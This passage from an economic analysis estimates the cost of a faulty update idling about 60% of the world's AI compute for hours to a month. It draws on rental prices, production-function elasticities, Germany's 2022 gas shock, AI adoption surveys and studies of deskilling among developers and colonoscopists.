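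| Basis | Dollars per H100-equivalent hour | Cost of 3 idle days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modelled cost of owning and running the chips | about 1.20 | $2.1 billion |
| OpenAI's cloud spending in 2025 | about 1.70 | $3.0 billion |
| Rental index used by Newkirk and colleagues | 2.40 | $4.1 billion |
| H100 rentals, October 2026 | 2.74 | $4.7 billion |
| B200 rentals, late November 2026 | about 4.20 | $7.3 billion |
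| Anthropic's rent for Colossus 1 | up to 5.70 | $9.8 billion |

*Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (Kingsley, 2026), the source for the first row, models a site with 720 accelerators and a total cost of $19.1 million a year. That is about $3 per accelerator-hour, or $1.20 per H100-equivalent-hour if each accelerator is equivalent to 2.5 H100s. Many of the model's inputs are assumptions, including the price of the racks. The second row is based on Epoch AI, which cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its fleet grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Dividing that spending by the midpoint of the fleet's size gives about $1.70 per H100-equivalent-hour.

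The recent rental prices come from two EconoTimes articles, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200, a newer Nvidia chip, rented for $9.52 an hour and does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. The median advertised H100 price was $3.53 an hour, higher than the $2.74 in actual transactions. The Colossus figure is an upper limit, because Anthropic's payment of up to $15 billion a year also covers part of a second site, and Epoch AI thinks it may include a large premium.

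A range of $1.20 to $4.20 seems reasonable for the whole fleet. Owners would save very little of this if the chips sat idle. In Kingsley's model, 87% of the total cost goes to recovering the cost of the equipment and buildings, and less than 4% goes to electricity.

Some of the idle hours would have produced nothing anyway. Kingsley calculates that the site turns 59.6% of its theoretical capacity into answers that customers can use. Most of the rest is unsold time and capacity that the operator keeps free for bursts of requests. This doesn't justify cutting the estimate by 40%, though, because companies know about such losses when they decide how much rent to pay.

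A more serious limitation is that rental prices measure what one more chip is worth when all the others are working. If 24 million chips stopped working, both the surviving chips and the missing ones would be worth much more.

### Lost sales and losses to users

AI companies would lose less in sales than the idle chips are worth. Sales are growing too fast for last year's figures to be of much use. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. The estimate here assumes that AI services bring in a total of $200 billion a year, or $23 million an hour. The true figure could easily be half or double that.

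In the earlier capacity calculation, between 5% and 43% of demand went unmet, depending on how many surviving training chips operators switch to serving. If sales fell in proportion, companies would lose between $80 million and $700 million in 3 days, and up to $7 billion in 30 days. A short outage would probably cost them less than this, because subscribers have already paid for the month and might get only a small credit. Overload could increase the loss.

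The idle chips are worth several times more than the lost AI sales for three reasons. About 40% of compute in the worked example does training and research, which bring in no money that day. Investors also pay for chips in the hope of future profits, so today's rents can exceed what today's customers pay. Kingsley's site, for instance, would cover only about a third of its costs at the assumed token price. Finally, a lot of compute serves advertising, whose revenue doesn't count as AI sales.

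Meta earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, or about $440 million a day. If a loss of accelerators forced it to choose posts and advertisements with a cruder system that earned 20% less, it would lose about $88 million a day. The 20% is a guess, and advertisers would probably spend some of the money elsewhere or later.

Users would lose more than they pay, especially those who use free chatbots. In a *Wall Street Journal* article, Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) described an experiment in which Americans chose between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for money. On average, they wanted $98 to give it up. Across 82 million American users, that made a month's access worth about $8 billion, far more than companies earned from those users.

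If a billion people valued a month's access to chatbots at an average of $30, losing all access for a month would cost them $30 billion. If 5% to 43% of demand went unmet for 30 days, a proportional loss would be $1.5 billion to $13 billion. A person who can't use a chatbot for 4 hours probably loses less than a proportional share of the monthly value, since most questions can wait that long.

Adding any of these amounts to the value of the idle chips would count part of the loss twice, because customers' payments ultimately pay for the chips. Sales that move to a rival with working chips are a loss to one company but not to the economy.

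### Why a large shock can cost more than its share

In *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, Hulten (1978) proved the standard rule for estimating how much a shock to one industry or input reduces the whole economy's output. For a small shock in an efficient economy, the percentage loss of output equals the percentage size of the shock multiplied by the affected industry's sales as a share of the economy. For an input such as compute, the input's share of costs replaces the sales share. If AI compute accounts for 0.5% of costs and 1% of it stops, output falls by about 0.005%.

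The reasoning is that companies buy more of an input until the last unit is worth only what it costs, so losing that unit costs them roughly its price. They would give up their least valuable uses of computing first, such as summaries that few people read. With a loss of 60%, they would also have to give up uses worth far more than the price.

In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), Baqaee and Farhi modeled the effects of larger shocks. When an input with poor substitutes becomes scarce, its price and its share of total costs rise sharply, so each further loss does more damage than the one before. They calculated that this effect roughly tripled the impact of the 1970s oil shocks.

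A common formula captures the idea:

Y = [(1 − a) + a·x^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output as a fraction of its normal level, a is compute's normal share of costs, and x is the fraction of compute that remains. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily other inputs can replace compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = xᵃ. As σ approaches zero, other inputs become useless as replacements, and output falls by the same proportion as compute.

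For the reference case, let a be 0.5% and x be 0.4. At σ = 1:

Y = 0.4^0.005 = 0.9954

The economy loses 0.46% of output while the stoppage lasts. At σ = 0.25, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −3, and 0.4⁻³ is 15.6:

Y = (0.995 + 0.005 × 15.6)^(−1/3) = 0.977

The loss is now 2.3%, five times as large. Hulten's rule, which is meant for small losses, multiplies the cost share by the shock and gives 0.3%.

The next table adds two milder cases, in which the surviving chips meet 95% or 57% of AI demand, as in the earlier capacity calculation.

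| Elasticity (σ) | Loss at x = 0.95 | Loss at x = 0.57 | Loss at x = 0.40 | Rise in the value of compute at x = 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.28% | 0.46% | 2.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.74% | 6-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 0.72% | 2.3% | 36-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 6.2% | 28% | 340-fold |

The elasticity hardly matters when only 5% of AI services are missing, but when 60% of compute is missing, the estimated loss ranges from a small fraction of output to more than a quarter of it, depending on the elasticity. The last column helps to judge which rows are believable. At σ = 0.25, an H100 that normally rents for $2.40 an hour would be worth about $85 an hour to the buyers who needed it most, which is conceivable for a company whose coding agents are all down. At σ = 0.1, it would be worth about $800 an hour, which few present uses of AI could justify.

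The cost share is uncertain too. If world output is $120 trillion a year, 0.5% is $600 billion. Valuing all 40 million running H100-equivalents at $2.40 an hour gives $840 billion a year, or 0.7%, while Kingsley's modelled cost gives about 0.35%. With σ = 0.25, the loss would be 1.7% if a = 0.35% and 4.4% if a = 1%.

Counting H100-equivalents may also understate the loss. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so newer systems can run more agents per unit of compute. A fault that mainly affected new chips could therefore remove more than 60% of the capacity to run agents.

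The formula probably overstates how productively companies would use the surviving compute, because it assumes that compute goes to whoever can produce the most with it. In practice, contracts would keep some chips on low-value jobs while other companies went without.

### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

The value 0.25 comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It used their public activity and Microsoft's records of when they started using AI tools. The study compared each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because a control from the same year might have been using AI privately.

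The gains from AI coding tools shrank at each step from writing code to publishing software. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more code changes than before. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. People still had to review the code, combine it and decide when it was ready.

Demirer and colleagues found that an elasticity of 0.25 at each step fits this pattern. If AI-written code could easily replace human effort in the later steps, releases would have risen nearly as much as code, but they rose much less.

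This number is only illustrative for the reference case, because it describes how AI's output combines with human effort inside software projects, whereas the formula above requires the elasticity between compute and everything else in the economy. Demirer and colleagues warn that software is the most advanced use of generative AI and that their estimates may not apply elsewhere. They also measured the effects of gaining AI, over weeks and months. A sudden loss could be worse at first than their estimates imply, because teams have reorganised around the tools.

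The same data are also consistent with a mild loss. If a developer who lost all AI tools went straight back to the old way of working, saved code changes would fall from 2.8 times the original level to 1, a drop of 64%. Releases would fall from 1.3 times to 1, a drop of 23%. Even the drop in releases may overstate the harm to the public, because Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total use of new apps in the four marketplaces they examined.

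A formula with a very low elasticity also implies that the economy could barely function with little AI compute, but in 2022 it had very little and already produced most of today's output. That makes a 28% loss hard to believe today, although a company that has replaced its staff with AI can't quickly return to its 2022 methods.

### A check from what people did without AI

The loss can also be estimated from its effect on workers instead of from the number of chips lost, using the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban and of ordinary outages. In the earlier calculation, which rested partly on guesses, an Italian developer who lost access to ChatGPT did about 27% less coding.

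Suppose 15% of world output comes from work for which people now regularly use AI. If people did 27% less of that work whenever AI was unavailable, and 5% to 43% of requests went unanswered, activity across the economy would fall by 0.2% to 1.7%. Finished output should fall by less than activity. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, the implied drop in releases is about 36% of the drop in saved code changes. Applying that ratio gives a loss of 0.07% to 0.6% of world output, or $0.7 billion to $6 billion over 3 days.

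This estimate overlaps with the lower half of the range from the production formula. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the two methods use different evidence, but both rely on a large guess. The 15% could be too high, since most people work in shops, farms, factories and care homes, and the 27% is probably too low for someone who directs a team of coding agents.

### The dispute over Russian gas

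Economists used the same kind of formula in 2022, when Germany was considering an immediate stop to Russian energy imports. Germany had been getting about 55% of its gas from Russia. In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) assumed that other suppliers could replace part of it, leaving the country short of about 30% of its gas. They estimated the loss at 0.5% to 3% of output.

Industry leaders and the government thought this far too optimistic. Engineers could point to factories that had no replacement for gas, and to others that needed those factories' products. Germany's central bank estimated that output would be about 5% lower than otherwise. Krebs (2022), in a study for a trade-union research institute, estimated a direct loss of 3% to 8%, plus a further loss as people cut their spending.

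Much of the disagreement was about σ, which can greatly change the estimated loss even when the gas shortage is the same. If gas makes up 1% of the economy and 30% of the gas disappears, the formula gives a loss of 0.4% at σ = 1, 2.3% at σ = 0.1, and 15% at σ = 0.04.

Russia itself then cut off most of the gas in stages, stopping deliveries through the main pipeline at the end of August 2022. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) examined the outcome in *The Power of Substitution*. Germans used roughly a fifth less gas that winter. Production in the most energy-intensive industries fell steeply, but total industrial production changed far less, partly because companies imported products such as ammonia that take a lot of gas to make. The German economy grew in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023.

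The moderate forecasts clearly did better than the catastrophic ones, but this was an imperfect test because companies had months to prepare, gas storage was nearly full by autumn, the winter was mild, and the government spent heavily to support households and businesses. Critics such as Krebs and Weber (2024) compare output with its pre-crisis trend and find a considerably larger loss.

Germany's experience is a good reason to doubt that a shortage of one input must stop everything that normally uses it. Users found replacements that the people running individual plants couldn't see. AI users may likewise switch to smaller models, skip unnecessary requests or ask a colleague.

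But substitution would be harder in a mass stoppage. Compute can't be stored the way gas can. The shortage would be worldwide, so a country could not import as much of the missing service, and nobody would have months to prepare. A low elasticity therefore makes more sense for the first hours of a stoppage than for its fourth week.

### Estimates for other lost services

Researchers have estimated the cost of losing several other technologies that many industries use. The table shows each estimate divided by the country's average daily output at about that time.

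| Loss | Estimate | Share of daily output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite navigation in the US | $1 billion a day | 1.7% |
| Satellite navigation in the UK, for 5 days | £5.2 billion in total | about 18% |
| Internet access in a highly connected country | $23.6 million a day per 10 million people | 1.9% |
| One of the top three cloud providers in the US, for 3 to 6 days | $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion in total | about 4% |

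The American navigation estimate comes from a 2019 study by the research institute RTI International, and the British one from a 2017 study by the consultancy London Economics. Facebook, which had an interest in discouraging internet shutdowns, commissioned Deloitte's 2016 estimate of their cost. The cloud scenario is from *Cloud Down* (2018), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling company AIR.

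These figures aren't very consistent. Britain isn't ten times as dependent on satellites as the United States, so much of that gap must come from what the two studies counted and how they valued it. An internet shutdown should also cost at least as much as losing one cloud company, because customers need the internet to reach any cloud company. The estimates are still useful as a rough check. If losing the whole internet for a short time costs about 2% of output, a 2.3% loss from missing AI compute looks high for 2026.

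Satellite navigation also shows why sales are a poor measure of dependence. The signals are free, so their sales are zero, but losing them would be expensive. Sales similarly understate dependence on free chatbots and AI features inside other software.

Electricity is the extreme case, and losing AI plainly isn't comparable to a blackout, which stops lights, pumps, tills and ordinary computers all at once. London Economics (2013) estimated that customers in Great Britain would lose about £17,000 for each megawatt-hour they went without on a winter working day, some 340 times the wholesale price of around £50. If an hour of compute were worth 340 times its $2.40 rental price, 24 million idle chips would cost nearly $20 billion an hour, more than the entire output of the world economy, which is about $14 billion an hour.

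Insured losses would be well below the total economic loss. In the Lloyd's scenario, insurance covered between $1.5 billion and $2.8 billion, about a fifth of the damage. Parametrix expected insurance to cover a similar share of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage.

One estimate concerns AI chips themselves. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, calculated what the world would lose if inspectors regularly took chips offline to check that nobody had tampered with them. He supposed that they would examine 0.023% of all chips each year and that each examination would put 100 chips out of use for a day. To avoid understating the cost, he also supposed that AI chips produced the whole of world output:

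0.023% × 100/365 = 0.006% of world output

Baker used a similar method to estimate the cost of interruptions from nuclear inspections at 0.002% of world output. He assumed that nuclear power sales make up 0.4% of world output and that plants lose two days a year. He describes both numbers as extremely rough.

If AI chips instead account for 0.5% of the economy, his inspections would cost about $38 million a year. By the same proportional method, losing 60% of compute for 3 days would cost about $3 billion, as much as 78 years of inspections. So even if routine checks are very cheap for chips with updatable rules, one bad update could cost more than decades of them. The proportional method also leaves out the extra damage from a shortage this large.

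### Postponed work and adaptation

All the output estimates so far are gross, meaning they count work missed during the stoppage even if people make it up later. For example, a programmer who loses an agent at 2 p.m. may review old code instead and return to the original task the next morning, in which case the employer loses very little.

The share of lost output that people later make up should fall as the stoppage gets longer. The final table assumes that they recover 80% after a 4-hour stoppage, 50% after 3 days and 20% after 30 days. These figures are judgements, loosely based on the earlier examples. The customs brokerage needed 20 working days to clear a 3-day backlog, and it would have to find the staff time to do so. AI services may also have little spare capacity for catching up, because Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

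Adaptation, by contrast, reduces the daily loss as a stoppage continues. If σ were 0.25 for the first week of a 30-day stoppage and 0.5 after that, the average loss would be 1.1% instead of 2.3%, and the total would fall from about $230 billion to $110 billion. The upper estimate for 30 days therefore applies only if people hardly adapt.

A delay to research might cost more than the missing services, although this is very speculative. If AI progress adds half a percentage point to the world's yearly growth and the stoppage sets that progress back by 18 days, or 60% of a month, output would be about 0.025% lower than otherwise, or $30 billion a year, until researchers caught up. They might catch up quickly, since they could keep reading, planning experiments and analysing old results. People who think AI development is moving too fast might not regard the delay as a loss.

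If the chips never restarted, replacing them would cost more than nearly every other estimate here. Kingsley assumes $3.9 million for a rack of 72 accelerators, or about $22,000 per H100-equivalent at the conversion used above. Replacing 24 million H100-equivalents would cost about $520 billion. Many of the lost chips would be several years old and worth less than new ones, but buyers would be competing for a limited supply, so the bill might not be much lower.

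### Share prices and debt

Financial markets could spread the damage to people who have never used AI. As with Italy's ban, the lost profits alone would justify only a small fall in share prices. Prices would fall much further if investors expected lasting harm, for example because customers no longer trusted AI with important work.

AI shares can move that much on news, without any loss of chips. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, or nearly $600 billion, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. The fall had no obvious effect on the wider economy, and the shares later recovered.

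A longer slump in share prices would matter because people spend less when they feel poorer. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, estimated that Americans cut yearly spending by about 3.2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If the shares most closely tied to AI were worth $20 trillion and fell by 5% for a year, owners would be $1 trillion poorer and might spend $32 billion less. That is more than the largest estimate of the direct cost of a 3-day stoppage. The $1 trillion fall in share value isn't lost output, so it doesn't belong in the total.

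Investment may be even more sensitive. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. This spending already takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits, which leaves them less money for unexpected costs. If they responded to the accident by cutting this spending by 10% for a year, it would fall by $100 billion. But they might instead order extra chips from a second designer so that a single fault couldn't disable so much of their capacity again.

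AI companies would still face large bills during a stoppage. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for chips and related infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $110 million a day. If 60% of that paid for stopped chips and the contracts gave no refunds, the company would pay about $2 billion for nothing over 30 days. If they did, the cloud companies would bear the loss.

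Companies that borrowed money to buy chips would be the most likely to get into financial trouble. For example, a company that earns $100 million a year in rent, spends $20 million on running costs and owes lenders $60 million in annual payments has $20 million left. It could survive a 30-day stoppage, which would take away $8 million of rent, but a 90-day stoppage would take away $25 million and leave it unable to pay its lenders in full. It could fail much sooner if its largest tenant's contract allowed the tenant to leave after a long outage.

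Whether a few such failures would become a financial crisis depends on who holds the debt and how much those holders have borrowed. The reference case alone seems unlikely to cause a crisis if engineers soon explain and fix the fault, but it could if lenders already doubted that AI investments would pay for themselves.

### Ranges for the reference case

The ranges below assume that world output is $120 trillion a year, that 24 million of 40 million running H100-equivalents stop, and that all 24 million return undamaged. They leave out injuries and deaths, damage to electricity grids, delayed research, and any financial crisis. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some losses more than once. The last row applies the recovery shares above to the lowest and highest figures in the two estimates of missing output.

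| Estimate | 4 hours | 3 days | 30 days | Assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of idle chips | $115–400 million | $2.1–7.3 billion | $21–73 billion | $1.20 to $4.20 per H100-equivalent hour |
| AI companies' lost sales | $5–39 million | $0.08–0.7 billion | $0.8–7 billion | sales of $200 billion a year; 5% to 43% of demand unmet |
| Loss to users beyond what they pay | $8–72 million | $0.15–1.3 billion | $1.5–13 billion | a billion users who value a month at $30; same unmet demand |
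| Missing output, from studies of lost access | $40–340 million | $0.7–6 billion | $7–62 billion | AI-assisted work is 15% of output; 27% less activity without AI; finished output falls 36% as much |
| Missing output, from the production formula | $160 million–1.3 billion | $3–23 billion | $30–230 billion | a = 0.5%, x = 0.4; simple proportion for the low end, σ = 0.25 for the high end |
| Output never made up | $8–250 million | $0.4–11 billion | $6–180 billion | people later make up 80%, 50% and 20% of missing output |

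## How the stakes grow with dependence: adoption data and studies of lost skill

The cost estimates above describe the economy of late 2026. The same accident would do more damage later if people used AI for more of their work, if they found it harder to manage without AI at short notice, or if more of them relied on the same chips. These three factors can change separately. For example, a company that doubles its use of AI but keeps its staff practised at working without it has more work at risk, but can still do most of that work if the AI fails. If a company dismisses its translators, it becomes more fragile even if its use of AI doesn't increase.

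### Use, staffing and concentration

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, and from 18.1% to 27.6% in health care and social assistance. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated that use among businesses with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because the Bureau had asked only about AI used in producing goods or services.

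Other estimates of adoption are higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI service in September 2026. That estimate uses corporate spending data from Ramp, whose customers may not be typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Counting users therefore exaggerates how much most companies would lose today. Use is growing much faster than the number of users, with AI providers processing about ten times as many tokens each year.

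Most companies also still employ the people who could do the work without AI. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. 2.0% said it had reduced employment, compared with 2.6% two years earlier. These percentages include businesses that don't use AI. If all the reductions were at the roughly 18% that did, about one AI user in nine had cut jobs. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

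The evidence on shared points of failure is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and their share is probably rising. According to You, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If two companies' combined share of the world's compute started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach 40% in about two and a half years.

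Companies are buying a wider range of chips. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, calculated that the five largest cloud operators spent 26.8% of their capital budgets on Nvidia products in the June quarter of 2026, down from 33.2% three quarters earlier. Some of that fall may reflect higher spending on buildings and power equipment, but Google's growing chip shipments also suggest a shift toward other chips.

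Physical concentration matters less when the cause is a faulty rule, because one bad update could reach every large site. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 large sites, some still under construction, have a capacity equal to about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. The average site's capacity therefore equals less than half a percent of deployed compute, so a fire at one would be a small event.

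### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, found evidence of dependence while trying to measure how AI affects developers' speed. In its first trial, in early 2025, experienced developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but had trouble recruiting because a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour.

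In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who took part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

This reluctance can be sensible. If AI stopped for 4 hours, the developer with the 20-hour task would finish sooner by waiting than by starting it by hand. If it stopped for three eight-hour working days, doing the task by hand would take 20 working hours and waiting would take 26. Many people would probably wait anyway, because they wouldn't know how long the stoppage would last.

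Developers who are unwilling to work without AI may still be able to, though, and METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour, which must have deterred some people. The measured speeds suggest that AI has become harder to replace, but they don't show by how much. Among the ten developers who took part in both trials, AI cut the time per task in the second trial by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown. At the 18% estimate, losing AI would make the same tasks take about 22% longer. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing from the trial.

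### Experiments on persistence and learning

People who lose access to AI may also do worse than if they had never used it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, in three experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. One group could use GPT-5 for the first 12 but lost access without warning for the last three. GPT-5 had been given the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The other group never had AI. The table compares the groups on the final three problems of each experiment, when nobody had AI.

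| Experiment | People analysed | Correct answers, AI group and others | Problems skipped, AI group and others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but AI helped weak participants reach that threshold. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the remaining groups were probably not equally good at fractions. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before giving anyone AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

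How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems without AI. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

An outage at work would differ from these experiments. The participants had used AI for only a few minutes, took the test immediately afterwards and lost nothing by skipping a problem, whereas an employee with a deadline has more reason to persist. The participants without AI had also just practised on the earlier problems, so some of the gap must come from missed practice rather than lost ability. Missed practice could still leave a company less able to work without AI if it continued for years.

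The evidence on new skills comes from tasks closer to real work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, and Anthropic, where the research took place, reports averages of 50% for that group and 67% for the other. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although all its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 others ran out of time.

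The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Four people who left all the coding to AI finished fastest but averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose their own methods. The quiz came straight after the tasks and measured how well people learned something new, not whether experts forgot what they knew.

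Nobody has good data on whether such effects add up across a whole workforce. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that AI companies' usage records show what people do with AI but not what they could do without it. Experiments measure unaided ability, but only in narrow groups. Fan proposes linking the two by testing people who agree to share their usage records.

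### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known study of lost skill among professionals concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study, by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and doctors then did some examinations with it and others without. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

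The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. Differences between patients might explain it, although one known difference would have had the opposite effect, because the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. But the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, and the average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly.

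Workload may have been a bigger problem. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

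Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a similar explanation in a letter about the study. They describe "skill reallocation", in which, once a tool does a task reliably, doctors practise it less and pay more attention to something else. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off so that doctors can still notice growths themselves. In their reply, the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

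A later Norwegian trial, which shared a researcher, Yuichi Mori, with the Polish study, did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between the results before and after AI in either group.

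The Norwegian trial is the stronger study because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors throughout. However, it had no comparison group, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was gone. The two studies' results overlap. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 11% to 47%, while the Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a true fall of 11% to 24% would fit both. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

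Professionals may therefore not quickly forget how to work without AI. The danger is probably greater for people who learn a job with AI from the start, and for organisations that stop employing anyone who learned it without AI.

### Repair dependence

The engineers who would fix a faulty update may rely on coding agents. If the update stops the chips that run those agents, the repair will be slower, and a short stoppage could become a longer one.

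Suppose a repair takes 3 days when agents are available. Engineers spend 24 hours finding the mistake and writing a correction, then 48 hours testing, signing and installing it. If the first part takes three times as long without agents, the whole repair takes 5 days. At the reference case's $58 million an hour for idle chips, the extra 2 days would cost about $2.8 billion.

Shen and Tamkin's debugging results are relevant because the engineers would have to find the cause of a failure. But firmware specialists have much more experience than someone learning a new library, and 40% of the world's compute would still be working. The engineers could probably get an agent from a company whose chips were unaffected. Their employer might hesitate to send its secret firmware code to another company's servers, and it would be better to settle that question before an accident.

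No published case seems to show engineers unable to repair a system because their agents were down. Gergely's *AI load breaks GitHub* offers weak evidence that they can manage without them. In April 2026, a bug at GitHub silently undid earlier changes when customers combined several new ones, affecting 2,092 sets of changes. GitHub could not restore the code, so customers had to go through their records and put the missing pieces back themselves. They could do this manually, but nothing prevented them from using AI, so the episode doesn't show how they would have coped without it.

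Protection would be cheap. Renting 1,000 H100-equivalents of another designer's chips at $2.40 an hour each would cost $21 million a year, and the chips could do ordinary work until the repair team needed them. The team would have to practise using an agent on those chips before an emergency, to make sure the software runs.

### What a tenfold larger cost share would do

The production formula behind the earlier cost estimates shows how much more an accident could cost if the economy relied more on AI. With AI compute at 0.5% of costs, 60% of it lost and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, output falls by 2.3%. If compute's share of costs rises to 5%, the formula gives

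Y = (0.95 + 0.05 × 15.6)^(−1/3) = 0.83

Output then falls by about 17%, or $55 billion a day at today's level of world output. A 3-day stoppage would cost $165 billion and a 30-day stoppage about $1.6 trillion, before subtracting any lost work that people make up. The next table uses the same elasticity and varies the size of the accident.

| Compute lost | Output lost if compute is 0.5% of costs | Output lost if compute is 5% of costs |
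| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 17% |

A 5% share would mean spending $6 trillion a year on AI compute. Epoch AI reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70% a year. At that rate, spending would grow tenfold in a little over four years, but Epoch AI says this growth may not continue after 2026.

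The 17% estimate could be too high. The elasticity, σ, comes from a study of software projects, and other work may adapt more easily. With σ at 0.5 the loss is 7%, and with σ at 1 it is 4.5%. The calculation also assumes that today's output depends on all compute. If 40% of compute went to training and research, compute for current production would be only 3% of costs, and the loss would be about 11%. Operators could reduce the loss further by using surviving training chips to serve customers.

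Like the largest losses in the earlier estimates, this 17% loss is hard to reconcile with what the economy produced before AI. If AI had raised world output by 10%, a 17% drop would leave output 8% lower than it would have been without AI. But by the time AI compute made up 5% of costs, many companies might no longer have the staff to return to their old methods.

### What could keep the stakes down

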